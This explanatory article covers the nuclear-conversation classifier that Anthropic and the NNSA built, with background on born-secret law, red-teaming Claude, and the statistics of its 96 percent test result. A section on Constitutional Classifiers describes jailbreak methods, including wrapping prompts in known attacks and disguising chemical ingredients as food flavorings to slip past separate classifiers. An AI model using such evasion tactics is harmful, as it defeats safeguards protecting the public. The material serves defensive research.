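# The nuclear-risk conversation classifier built by Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration

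## Background: nuclear secrecy, the NNSA and how a classifier is judged

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency inside the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and the department's national laboratories. That day, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the aim as distinguishing a scientist asking Claude about reactors from a spy probing it for weapons secrets. Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests on messages written for the tests, and had already begun running the classifier on real Claude conversations.

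### The agency and its laboratories

Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) describes the NNSA as a semi-autonomous agency in charge of maintaining the nuclear stockpile. The agency also works against proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to countries or groups that lack them. The U.S. Code uses the term "nuclear security enterprise" for the laboratories and factories that do the technical work. Three laboratories (Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California) design the weapons and vouch for their condition. The production sites include the Pantex Plant in Texas and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee.

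Nearly everyone in the United States who knows how a modern nuclear weapon works learned it inside the US nuclear weapons enterprise. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, an AI developer needs someone who can assess the model's answers. In most subjects, it can hire an expert or consult the published literature, but nuclear weapons experts may not explain their assessments to anyone without a security clearance. A company's own staff could easily mistake a fluent but wrong answer for a dangerous one, or overlook a dull remark that would save a weapons program a year of work. Anthropic said it went to the NNSA because the information is sensitive, calling the evaluation of such risks "challenging for a private company acting alone".

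### Information that is secret from birth

Most classified information in the United States becomes secret when an official decides that releasing a document would damage national security and marks it classified, under rules that the president sets by executive order. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear weapons information. Congress passed the first version in 1946, which continued what *Security Classification of Information* calls the "comprehensive, rigid controls" of the wartime Manhattan Project. Congress replaced it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force.

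The 1954 Act created no list of secret documents. It defined a subject. Restricted Data, as the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* sets out the definition, means all information concerning

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons,
- the production of special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and
- the use of that material to produce energy,

except for whatever the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The National Academies' *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) called this definition broad and elastic. It also described how the department reads it: Restricted Data is "born classified", a protected secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to decide anything. The more common name for the doctrine is "born secret". Who produced the information, and where, makes no difference.

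Taken literally, the third item on the list would cover much of any textbook on nuclear power. Such textbooks are legal because the government has declassified most of the science of civilian reactors. The line between open reactor physics and secret weapons physics therefore depends partly on official decisions, and an outsider can't locate it from the physics alone.

The doctrine also applies to private research, and the Energy Department has used the Act to classify privately generated information in at least two known cases. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, first reported that this had happened only once, for a laser-based uranium enrichment process called SILEX. It corrected the report after the director of the department's Office of Classification remembered at least one other case, also in laser enrichment.

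The Department of Energy restricts some information that it cannot classify but that someone could use to get around a facility's security. It calls this Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. People without a clearance can see it if they have a reason to, but the public cannot. The category is still in use, and the department's *CTI Course Catalog* (2025) offers a course for the officials who review documents for it.

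The NNSA's risk indicators, the list of topics and technical details from which Anthropic made its classifier, were likewise controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's staff could work with them. *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an Energy Department booklet, is a precedent. It lists subjects and words that suggest an unmarked document may contain Restricted Data. The booklet is an "awareness tool" and can't be used to declassify anything. Such a list can point towards secrets without containing them, but it is presumably less precise as a result, because its compilers may have to leave out the details that would best separate a dangerous question from a harmless one.

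### When public facts add up to a secret

In 1978 the editors of The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. Over six months he visited weapons plants and interviewed Energy Department employees, usually telling them who he was. From this he pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the department and asked it to check its technical accuracy. The department answered that a significant part of the text was Restricted Data, offered to help rewrite the article, and sued when the editors decided to publish it anyway.

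The government conceded that some of Morland's material was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The magazine replied that any diligent seeker could find the same facts. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Robert Warren (1979) sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first of its kind against an American publication. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster, as a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognize which facts mattered and ask the right questions.

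Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public realm, so he never had to decide what the law would require if every piece had been public. The ruling is therefore narrower than the idea people often cite it to support, that public facts can become secret in combination.

Other people worked out much the same design from open sources. The government dropped its case after a Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter by one of them, a computer programmer named Chuck Hansen, in September 1979. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records a dismissal on 1 October, and Morland's article came out that November. No appeals court ever ruled on the doctrine. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in a First Amendment encyclopedia, still counts Warren's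 opinion as a precedent. Later judges may find it persuasive, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them.

In April 1979, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's court filings in the lawsuit had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. This matters for any joint project between a weapons agency and a private company, because an expert who marks an answer right or wrong reveals information. The NNSA would face the same problem when judging a chatbot's answers.

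The other standard example is a term paper by John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate with middling grades. In 1976 he set out to show that a student could design a plausible atomic bomb on paper from public information. He used declassified reports, his own derivations, and phone calls he made under false pretenses to contractors and chemical companies. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, had promised to tell him nothing classified, and gave the paper an A. Time magazine later wrote that the sources were all public but that the assembled paper became a top-secret document.

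That version, which would closely parallel the Morland case, is doubtful. Dyson took the paper out of circulation himself; neither the FBI nor any other part of the government seized it. Nobody knows whether the bomb would have worked, and Dyson thought the sketch was too rough for the question to have a meaning. He was frightened by how quickly a twenty-year-old had collected the information. In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, Lange concludes that the public finally grasped that no nuclear secrets were left, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson in Time. The Phillips story is therefore decent evidence that assembling public facts can produce something worrying, but it shows little about how the law responds.

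### Could a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

A language model does something like what Morland and Phillips did when it combines scattered public material on request. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may therefore apply to it. They write that output containing instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

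The Act punishes communicating the data with intent to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to do so. A developer would protest that it had no such belief. Zhang and Henderson answer that Warren inferred the magazine's state of mind from the harmfulness of the article, and that AI companies have made prosecution easier by warning in public about what their models might soon reveal. They cite Anthropic, which wrote in October 2024 that models were getting substantially closer to real nuclear and biological risks. They also suggest that if a company keeps its model on its own servers and can filter the answers, only the answers may be born secret. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, the weights themselves might be born secret, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

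No court has tested this argument, which relies on a trial ruling that the government abandoned before an appeals court could review it. It also faces constitutional objections. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research, but they think such classification would be a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. American courts are very hostile to prior restraints. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects text that language models generate. Even without a court ruling, a careful company has reason for concern, because if Zhang and Henderson are right, a developer that presses its own model for weapons details, simply to test it, could produce Restricted Data on its own computers.

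Zhang and Henderson end by asking whether restricting information is the right tool if anyone with a capable model can reconstruct the secrets. Phillips reached a similar view fifty years ago, and he wanted his paper to show that plutonium needed "stronger safeguards".

### Two meanings of "safeguards"

Phillips was thinking of physical material, and "safeguards" still has that sense in nuclear law. It means the inspections and bookkeeping an authority uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit facilities, measure the uranium and plutonium, compare the quantities with the operator's records, and install seals and cameras. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critique of how the AI industry's demand for power is affecting nuclear regulation, uses the word this way when it discusses risks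 to nuclear safeguarding.

AI companies use the word "safeguard" differently, to mean any measure against misuse of a model, such as a filter on its answers or a system that monitors for suspicious accounts. Anthropic's Safeguards team helped to build the nuclear classifier, which the company describes as an experimental addition to its "Safeguards framework". The classifier does not track nuclear material or play any part in inspections.

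### How to score a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. Anthropic compares its own to an email spam filter, which labels each incoming message as junk or not. Such a program typically scores each item and flags those above a threshold. The system's owner decides separately whether to block flagged items, pass them to a reviewer or just count them.

With two labels, there are two ways to be right and two to be wrong. For a spam filter, a true positive is a piece of spam that the filter flags, and a false negative is spam that it misses. A false positive is a wanted message that it flags by mistake, and a true negative is a wanted message that it lets through. All the usual measures come from counting these four outcomes:

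- The detection rate is the share of all spam that the filter flags: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
- The false positive rate is the share of all wanted mail that it flags: false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are spam: true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.
- Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter labels correctly.

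The base rate is the share of all messages that are spam before filtering, so it doesn't depend on the filter. Here are invented figures for one filter on two batches of 100,000 messages. Half of the first batch is spam, and almost none of the second is.

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam in the batch (base rate) | 50,000 (50%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| True positives | 45,000 | 90 |
| False negatives | 5,000 | 10 |
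| False positives | 500 | 999 |
| True negatives | 49,500 | 98,901 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |

The filter has the same detection rate and the same false positive rate in both columns. In batch A, though, a flag almost always means spam, while in batch B eleven flags out of twelve are false alarms. Batch B has so much wanted mail and so little spam that the one percent of wanted mail the filter wrongly flags far outnumbers the spam it catches.

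Accuracy can be badly misleading because it moves the other way. It is higher in batch B, where the flags are nearly worthless. A filter that flagged nothing would be even more accurate on that batch, at 99.9 percent, but its detection rate would be zero.

Developers tend to test classifiers on batches like A, because a test with very few positives is a poor measure of detection. Real traffic is more often like batch B. Anthropic notes that nuclear conversations with AI systems are rare, and conversations in which someone is actually seeking a weapon must be much rarer. At such a low base rate, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate, and even a rate of a small fraction of a percent can matter.

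Lowering a classifier's threshold usually catches more of the bad cases but also flags more innocent ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Warren weighed a similar choice in 1979 and called it the "disparity of risk": wrongly silencing a magazine would do serious harm that could be put right later, but the harm from wrongly letting it publish might be permanent. The same reasoning favors a low threshold for a nuclear classifier, as long as reviewers can keep up with the flags and students can still get help with their reactor coursework.

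## April 2024 to summer 2025: from secret testing of Claude to a working classifier

The classifier came out of about a year of secret tests. In April 2024 NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. Red-teaming means trying to make a system do what it should not, in this case help with nuclear weapons. The public first learned of the tests in November 2024 from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot program was to run through February 2025 so that the agency could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out in June 2024.

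Anthropic put Claude in a Top Secret cloud through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. It believed that nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in such a setting before. If Claude assembled Restricted Data in reply to a tester, the data would be on computers cleared to hold it.

According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the government did this red-teaming itself. The NNSA supplied the questions and judged Claude's answers. Anthropic provided the model and some methods it had already developed for finding and reducing the risk that Claude would help with other weapons, especially biological ones. The NNSA adapted these methods to nuclear subjects.

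Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. Its March 2025 progress report includes charts of Claude's abilities in cybersecurity and biology but gives no nuclear results. The report concludes that current models fell short of posing substantially elevated risks to national security, but it doesn't show how far the nuclear tests support that conclusion. The later decision to build a classifier is only weak evidence that the testers saw something worth watching for, because they might equally have wanted a monitor in place before any model became dangerous.

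Anthropic's announcement of 21 August 2025 dates the partnership to April 2024, but its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Opus 4.6, dates a "formal partnership" from February 2024. Perhaps the two sides signed an agreement in February and the testers got access to a model in April. That would fit the release of Claude 3 Sonnet in March, though Anthropic has not explained the difference. The start date slightly affects estimates of how long the classifier took to build. Anthropic wrote that joint work on safeguards started after a year of red-teaming, which leaves four or five months before the announcement if red-teaming began in April 2024, or about six if it began in February.

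### The October 2024 memorandum

In October 2024, six months after the tests began, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that made this kind of testing a standing duty of the Energy Department. The memorandum made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers. The institute would also lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The memorandum explicitly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's role and gave the Energy Department the lead on it.

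The department got three deadlines:

- By late February 2025 (120 days), it was to "seek to develop", mainly through the NNSA, the capability to test quickly and systematically whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. A radiological risk involves radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.
- By late April (180 days), it was to use this capability for initial evaluations of a frontier model, finishing within 30 days of receiving the model.
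- By late July (270 days), and every year after that, it was to send the President an assessment summarizing each evaluation, recommending whether anyone needed to take corrective action, and judging whether the testing methods were good enough.

The White House wanted facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests and could use Restricted Data in them, because a tester has to compare a model's answer with a secret to find out whether the model has arrived at it. The facilities would also need automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers, and legal and technical arrangements for bringing in models quickly, including proprietary models and open-weight ones that anyone can download. The department was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Otherwise it might underrate a model that a determined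 user could improve.

None of these orders called for a classifier or for monitoring users. The closest they came was the recommendation on corrective action, which could cover steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. Companies took part voluntarily. Anthropic and the NNSA went further than the orders required by building a tool to monitor conversations, and Anthropic presented the classifier as a move from assessing the risk to monitoring for it.

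The NNSA planned to test more than one company's models. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a press release from the week of the memorandum, described the NNSA as leading nuclear-risk testing of frontier models on behalf of the whole government. The page *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, quotes budget plans for fiscal year 2025 that included more money for red-teaming a wide range of open-source and commercial AI systems.

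In November 2024 Axios reported that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president, but the red-teaming continued. On 7 May 2025 Teresa Robbins, then the NNSA's acting head, told a House subcommittee that the agency was using "innovative red-teaming techniques" against the risk that an adversary or a non-state group would use AI to develop a weapon of mass destruction (Robbins 2025, *Testimony Statement of Teresa Robbins*). She also listed AI among the technologies that lower the barrier to nuclear expertise. Her written testimony does not mention Anthropic or a classifier, although the company and the NNSA were probably building one by then.

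The rapid testing capability took longer to develop. In December 2025 the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, began investing $28.4 million in the NNSA. The fund's project description, *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, lists limited AI infrastructure that "prevents rapid evaluation of models" among the agency's weaknesses. The NNSA had reason to emphasize its weaknesses when seeking money, and some of the money is for tracking wildfires and assessing radiation accidents. Even so, the description suggests that the agency still lacked the capability the White House had wanted ten months earlier.

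### What the two sides exchange

| | Hands over | Keeps to itself |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | High-level metrics and guidance, the risk indicators, example prompts, verdicts on test labels | Classified information, detailed test results |
| Anthropic | Claude models, methods from its work on other weapons, the classifier's results on synthetic prompts | Users' conversations |

In its 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that it does not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations, and that the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic may therefore learn that a new model did worse than the last one without learning which answers worried the testers. It runs no nuclear evaluations itself, so it has no results of its own to compare with the agency's.

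A developer would normally read the transcripts in which its model gave dangerous help and then train the model to refuse similar requests, but it can't do this if the transcripts are secret. The risk indicators avoid this problem because they can describe worrying conversations without revealing how well Claude performed in them.

The system card's wording does not fit easily with the August 2025 announcement, which says the NNSA provided a list and example prompts, both more specific than a metric. Anthropic may count these as guidance, or the system card's sentence may apply only to evaluations of Anthropic's models.

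### Building the classifier

Anthropic wrote that the red-teaming informed the NNSA's list of risk indicators, but didn't say how. Presumably, experts who had spent months questioning Claude about weapons could tell dangerous lines of questioning from ones that only sounded alarming.

The NNSA designed the list to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was not classified, so Anthropic's team could read it, which Anthropic called crucial.

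Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which Anthropic published nine days before the nuclear announcement, describes the Safeguards team as a mix of specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The mix matters because a list of indicators does not determine what to flag, since the same technical term may appear in a weapons request, a museum guide and a history essay. Staff had to decide how much weight each indicator carries, whether several together mean more than one alone, and how the rest of the conversation changes an indicator's meaning. Anthropic has not described how they made these choices.

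To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. A company spokesperson put the number at more than 300 in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Each prompt had an expected label. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.

Anthropic says the NNSA then validated that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, while FedScoop reported that the agency confirmed whether the classifier's evaluations were correct. Comparing scores with labels takes no nuclear expertise, so if the agency did only that, its expertise added little at this step. Its experts were needed to judge whether the labels themselves were right, which staff without a clearance could easily get wrong.

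Anthropic refined the classifier using the agency's feedback and repeated the cycle to improve precision. It has not said how many rounds there were, what it changed between them, or whether it wrote new prompts for each round.

### Why the prompts were synthetic

Anthropic wrote that the hardest part of the work was bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company, rather than any technical problem. Each had excellent material for testing the classifier that it could not share with the other. The NNSA had records from a year of trying to get weapons help from Claude, parts of which might be classified. Anthropic had real conversations in which people asked about nuclear subjects, but giving them to a government agency would have compromised its users' privacy.

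Synthetic prompts contain neither information the NNSA can't share nor users' words. The NNSA can write examples at a level it is free to share, and Anthropic makes hundreds of variations from them. Both sides can then discuss the same prompts. Invented prompts also have a known purpose, whereas nobody may ever find out whether the user in a real conversation was a student or a spy.

The agency still reveals something whenever it approves or corrects a label, a problem the government also raised in its court filings in the Morland case. But labeling a prompt concerning or benign reveals much less than correcting a technical answer. Three hundred such verdicts hold at most 300 bits of information, about as much as forty typed characters, and less if most confirm what Anthropic expected. Even one verdict could reveal a secret if it answered the right question. The agency's protection against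 this is that the prompts were derived from examples it had chosen. Any comments it gave with the verdicts could have revealed more, and Anthropic has not described them.

### Three invented conversations

Suppose a physics student asks Claude to explain how control rods keep a power reactor steady, for a homework problem. A second user asks what each government wants in stalled talks about a country's uranium enrichment. A third asks for help designing a nuclear weapon.

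None of these conversations would go to the NNSA. The agency might instead supply an example prompt of each kind, and Anthropic would generate variations. The homework question might become one about medical isotopes, or the same question in Spanish. The question about the talks might become a request for a debate speech. The weapons request might be presented as research for a novel but still ask for the same technical details.

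The student's prompt and the open weapons request are easy to label. The news question is harder because it contains many words that also occur in weapons work, although the user only wants to understand diplomacy. The novelist's prompt is also hard because, despite its fictional purpose, it could be concerning depending on how much real engineering it asks for. It takes the NNSA's experts to judge that, and in this example they call it concerning.

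The classifier gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5. These scores are made up:

| Synthetic prompt | Expected label | Score in round one | Score in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor coursework | Benign | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| News about enrichment talks | Benign | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Request for weapon-design help | Concerning | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| The same request as research for a novel | Concerning | 0.58 | 0.71 |

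In round one, the classifier wrongly flags the news question. Anthropic could remove the false alarm by raising the threshold to 0.65, but the classifier would then miss the novelist's request. It is better to change the classifier itself, for instance by adding a description of ordinary talk about treaties and negotiations and by stating that a fictional frame does not make a technical request harmless. In round two, the prompts score far apart, and the old threshold separates them correctly.

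### What Anthropic has not made public

Outsiders can reconstruct the cycle but not the classifier. The list of risk indicators is controlled, so they can't check whether it covers the right subjects. Anthropic has not named the classifier's underlying model or disclosed the threshold for flagging a conversation, although its reference to the classifier's "scores" suggests that a threshold exists.

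It is also unclear whether Anthropic trained the classifier or only gave it instructions. Anthropic wrote that its classifiers in general are "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models". A prompted classifier is an ordinary model that receives written instructions along with each conversation it labels. In this case the instructions would contain the indicators or something based on them. A fine-tuned classifier is a model whose weights have been adjusted by training on many labeled examples. Prompting would suit a project that took a few months, because revising the classifier after each round of NNSA feedback would only require editing the instructions.

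Axios reported in August 2025 that Anthropic used synthetic prompts "to train and test" the classifier. If accurate, this would mean the classifier was fine-tuned, but the sentence is not reliable enough to establish that. In it, Axios conflated the prompts with the NNSA's list, which was separate, and Anthropic's own announcement mentions the prompts only as a way to validate the classifier. A few hundred examples would also be a small training set, especially if some had to be held back for testing.

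It is also unclear how much text the classifier labels at once. In the announcement, Anthropic variously described it as classifying queries, prompts, exchanges and conversations. The choice affects what the classifier can catch, because the novelist's opening message might look innocent by itself but worrying when read with Claude's reply or the nine messages that follow.

### From written rules to a classifier: a documented case

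Anthropic has described another of its classifiers in much more detail. In January 2025, a few months before the nuclear work began, Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed in *Constitutional Classifiers* how to turn written rules into a program that blocks dangerous exchanges. Anthropic has not said that it built the nuclear classifier the same way, so the method is useful here only as a comparison.

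The researchers wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every question in a field. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need help at many steps and could not tell good advice from bad, so getting an occasional answer would not help much.

They begin with a constitution, a set of plain-language rules that names harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules class acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to specify what is allowed, because otherwise the system refuses too much. A nuclear constitution would put the weapons request in a harmful category, and would need harmless categories for the student's homework and the question about the enrichment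 talks.

Next, the researchers use a "helpful-only" language model, which has not been trained to refuse, to write questions from every category, followed by both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of known attacks and have it generate new ones. To reduce false alarms, they add harmless queries supplied by outside contractors, so this step also uses no real conversations with Claude's users.

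For a nuclear version, having the model write harmful answers would be a problem, because accurate ones might count as Restricted Data. Anthropic could generate only the questions or keep the answers vague, but a classifier trained without truly dangerous answers would presumably be worse at recognizing them.

The last step is training. Sharma and colleagues fine-tune one Claude model to judge what users type and another to judge what the guarded model writes. The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing, so it gives a new score after every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. During training, the researchers adjust it to make the following quantity small:

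loss = λ × (next-token loss) + the sum, over every position k, of BCE(y, p_k)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_k is the classifier's estimate of the probability of harm after k tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as p_k moves away from y. Adding up the penalties over all positions rewards the classifier for recognizing a harmful answer early. The next-token loss measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text. Including it keeps the model from drifting too far from what it had already learned, and λ sets its weight.

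The researchers got better results when they replaced each score with the highest one so far. This matches how the system works in use, where an answer stops once a score passes the threshold and a lower score later can't restart it.

To test an early version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One appeared to, but the researchers traced its success to a fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later one, with a constitution for chemical weapons, blocked over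 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

Sharma and colleagues first tried prompted classifiers but preferred fine-tuned ones, because training let them fix weaknesses systematically and could greatly reduce the compute needed to run the classifier. This is a reason to think Anthropic would want to fine-tune a nuclear classifier too, at least eventually. But it had less need to, because the nuclear classifier began as a monitor on part of the traffic, whereas a classifier that blocks answers has to check every conversation in real time and withstand people trying to beat it.

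Anthropic replaced the system in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attackers had learned to exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers. For example, they had Claude refer to chemical ingredients as food flavorings, so that the answer looked harmless without the question. The new system judges the question and answer together. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased computation by 50 percent, so Anthropic added a first check that uses less computation. This check is a probe, a simple classifier that works on the numbers Claude computes internally while writing. Only exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious go on to the stronger classifier. The full system adds about 1 percent to computation, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries.

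A two-stage classifier would suit nuclear conversations because they are rare. The first stage uses little compute and can produce many false positives, because if it flags a student's homework question, the question goes to a more accurate second stage and the student never notices.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the new system, also shows one way to choose a threshold. To compare designs fairly, the researchers set each one to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with an AI model, then measured how many attacks got through. A developer could set a nuclear classifier's threshold the same way without showing the government any user conversations, but would still need someone with the NNSA's knowledge to judge whether the classifier catches enough at that setting.

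## August 2025: what the 96 percent test result shows

Anthropic reported that, in a test on synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that there were more than 300 prompts. The short announcement on Anthropic's main website gives only the rounded overall figure of 96 percent, without separate figures for misses and false positives.

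Several news outlets misreported the test result. Axios first wrote that the classifier had mislabeled 5.2 percent of benign conversations as harmful, then corrected the story to say that the 5.2 percent were harmful conversations labeled benign. Firstpost's *How US built new tool to stop AI from making nuclear weapons* (2025) contains the same mistake uncorrected. Its readers would think that the classifier catches every harmful conversation and flags some benign ones. In the test, it missed about one in nineteen harmful conversations and flagged no benign ones. TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* says the classifier spots dangerous prompts with 96 percent accuracy, which confuses the detection rate with the share of all labels that were correct.

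### Reconstructing the test set

The text of the announcement gives percentages and no counts, but the percentages limit what the counts can be. Since there were no false positives, every error was a missed concerning prompt. The classifier missed 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts, and these misses made up 3.8 percent of all prompts. The concerning share of the test set was therefore about

0.038 / 0.052 = 0.73

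or 73 percent. Because Anthropic rounded its figures, the share could be anything from 71 to 75 percent.

The counts also have to be whole numbers. A set of 316 prompts fits all three figures:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

These counts are a reconstruction, and similar counts also fit. With twelve misses, the total could be from 312 to 319. Eleven misses would imply fewer than 300 prompts, which contradicts the spokesperson's figure, and thirteen would imply about 340. The reconstruction also assumes that the spokesperson's 300 prompts and the published percentages describe the same test. Anthropic ran more than one round of testing, and if the 300 were a total over all the rounds, the test behind the percentages could have been much smaller. For example, three misses in 79 prompts would produce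 the same percentages.

If the reconstruction is roughly right, Anthropic tested the classifier on nearly three concerning prompts for every benign one. That mix is sensible for measuring how often the classifier misses concerning prompts, but it leaves only about 85 benign prompts for measuring how often it raises a false alarm.

### How much chance could have affected the figures

If Anthropic had generated a fresh set of prompts in the same way, the classifier would probably have scored a little differently. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. The classifier detected 219 of 231 prompts, which gives an interval of about 91 to 97 percent by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions. The classifier might therefore miss 3 to 9 percent of such prompts.

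The false positive rate takes a different calculation, because there were no errors to count. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a fraction f of all benign prompts of this kind. The chance that it passes 85 of them without an error is (1 − f) multiplied by itself 85 times:

P(no false positives) = (1 − f)^85

A clean result would happen about once in 7,700 tests if f were 10 percent, so the test rules that out, but it would happen 43 percent of the time if f were 1 percent. The usual upper bound, the value of f at which a clean result has a 5 percent chance, is about 3.5 percent here. The other reconstructions give upper bounds between 3.0 and 3.7 percent.

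A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless question in thirty could therefore still have produced zero false positives in this test. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without an error. Most of them would have been easy to obtain, since people generally don't need a security clearance to recognize that a homework question about control rods is harmless.

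Both calculations treat every prompt as independent evidence, which overstates the strength of the evidence. Ten variations on one question about medical isotopes provide less evidence about the classifier than ten unrelated questions, and Anthropic has not said how many NNSA examples the prompts came from. As an extreme case, suppose the 85 benign prompts came from 17 examples, five from each, and all five variations of an example always get the same label. The test would then contain only 17 independent results, and the upper bound on the false positive rate would rise from 3.5 percent to 16 percent. The appropriate bound is presumably between those two figures, since variations in wording or language sometimes change a classifier's answer.

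### What the figures imply when concerning conversations are rare

Accuracy depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the classifier. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the share of concerning prompts, then

accuracy = d × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b)

In the test, the classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Concerning prompts made up 73 percent of the total, so its accuracy was 96.2 percent. At the same detection and false positive rates, it would have scored 97.4 percent if half of the prompts had been concerning, and 99.5 percent if one in ten had been. The 96 percent figure partly depends on how many prompts of each kind Anthropic chose to generate, so it can't be compared with the accuracy of another classifier on a different mix.

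Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends even more on the mix:

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

In the test, precision was 100 percent. On live traffic it could be far lower. Suppose that people have a million nuclear-related conversations with Claude over some period, and that 100 of them are concerning. Both numbers are invented, because Anthropic has published neither. Suppose also that the classifier detects 94.8 percent of the concerning conversations, as it did in the test, so that it flags about 95 and misses about 5. The number of false flags then depends on the false positive rate:

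| False positive rate | False flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 35,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

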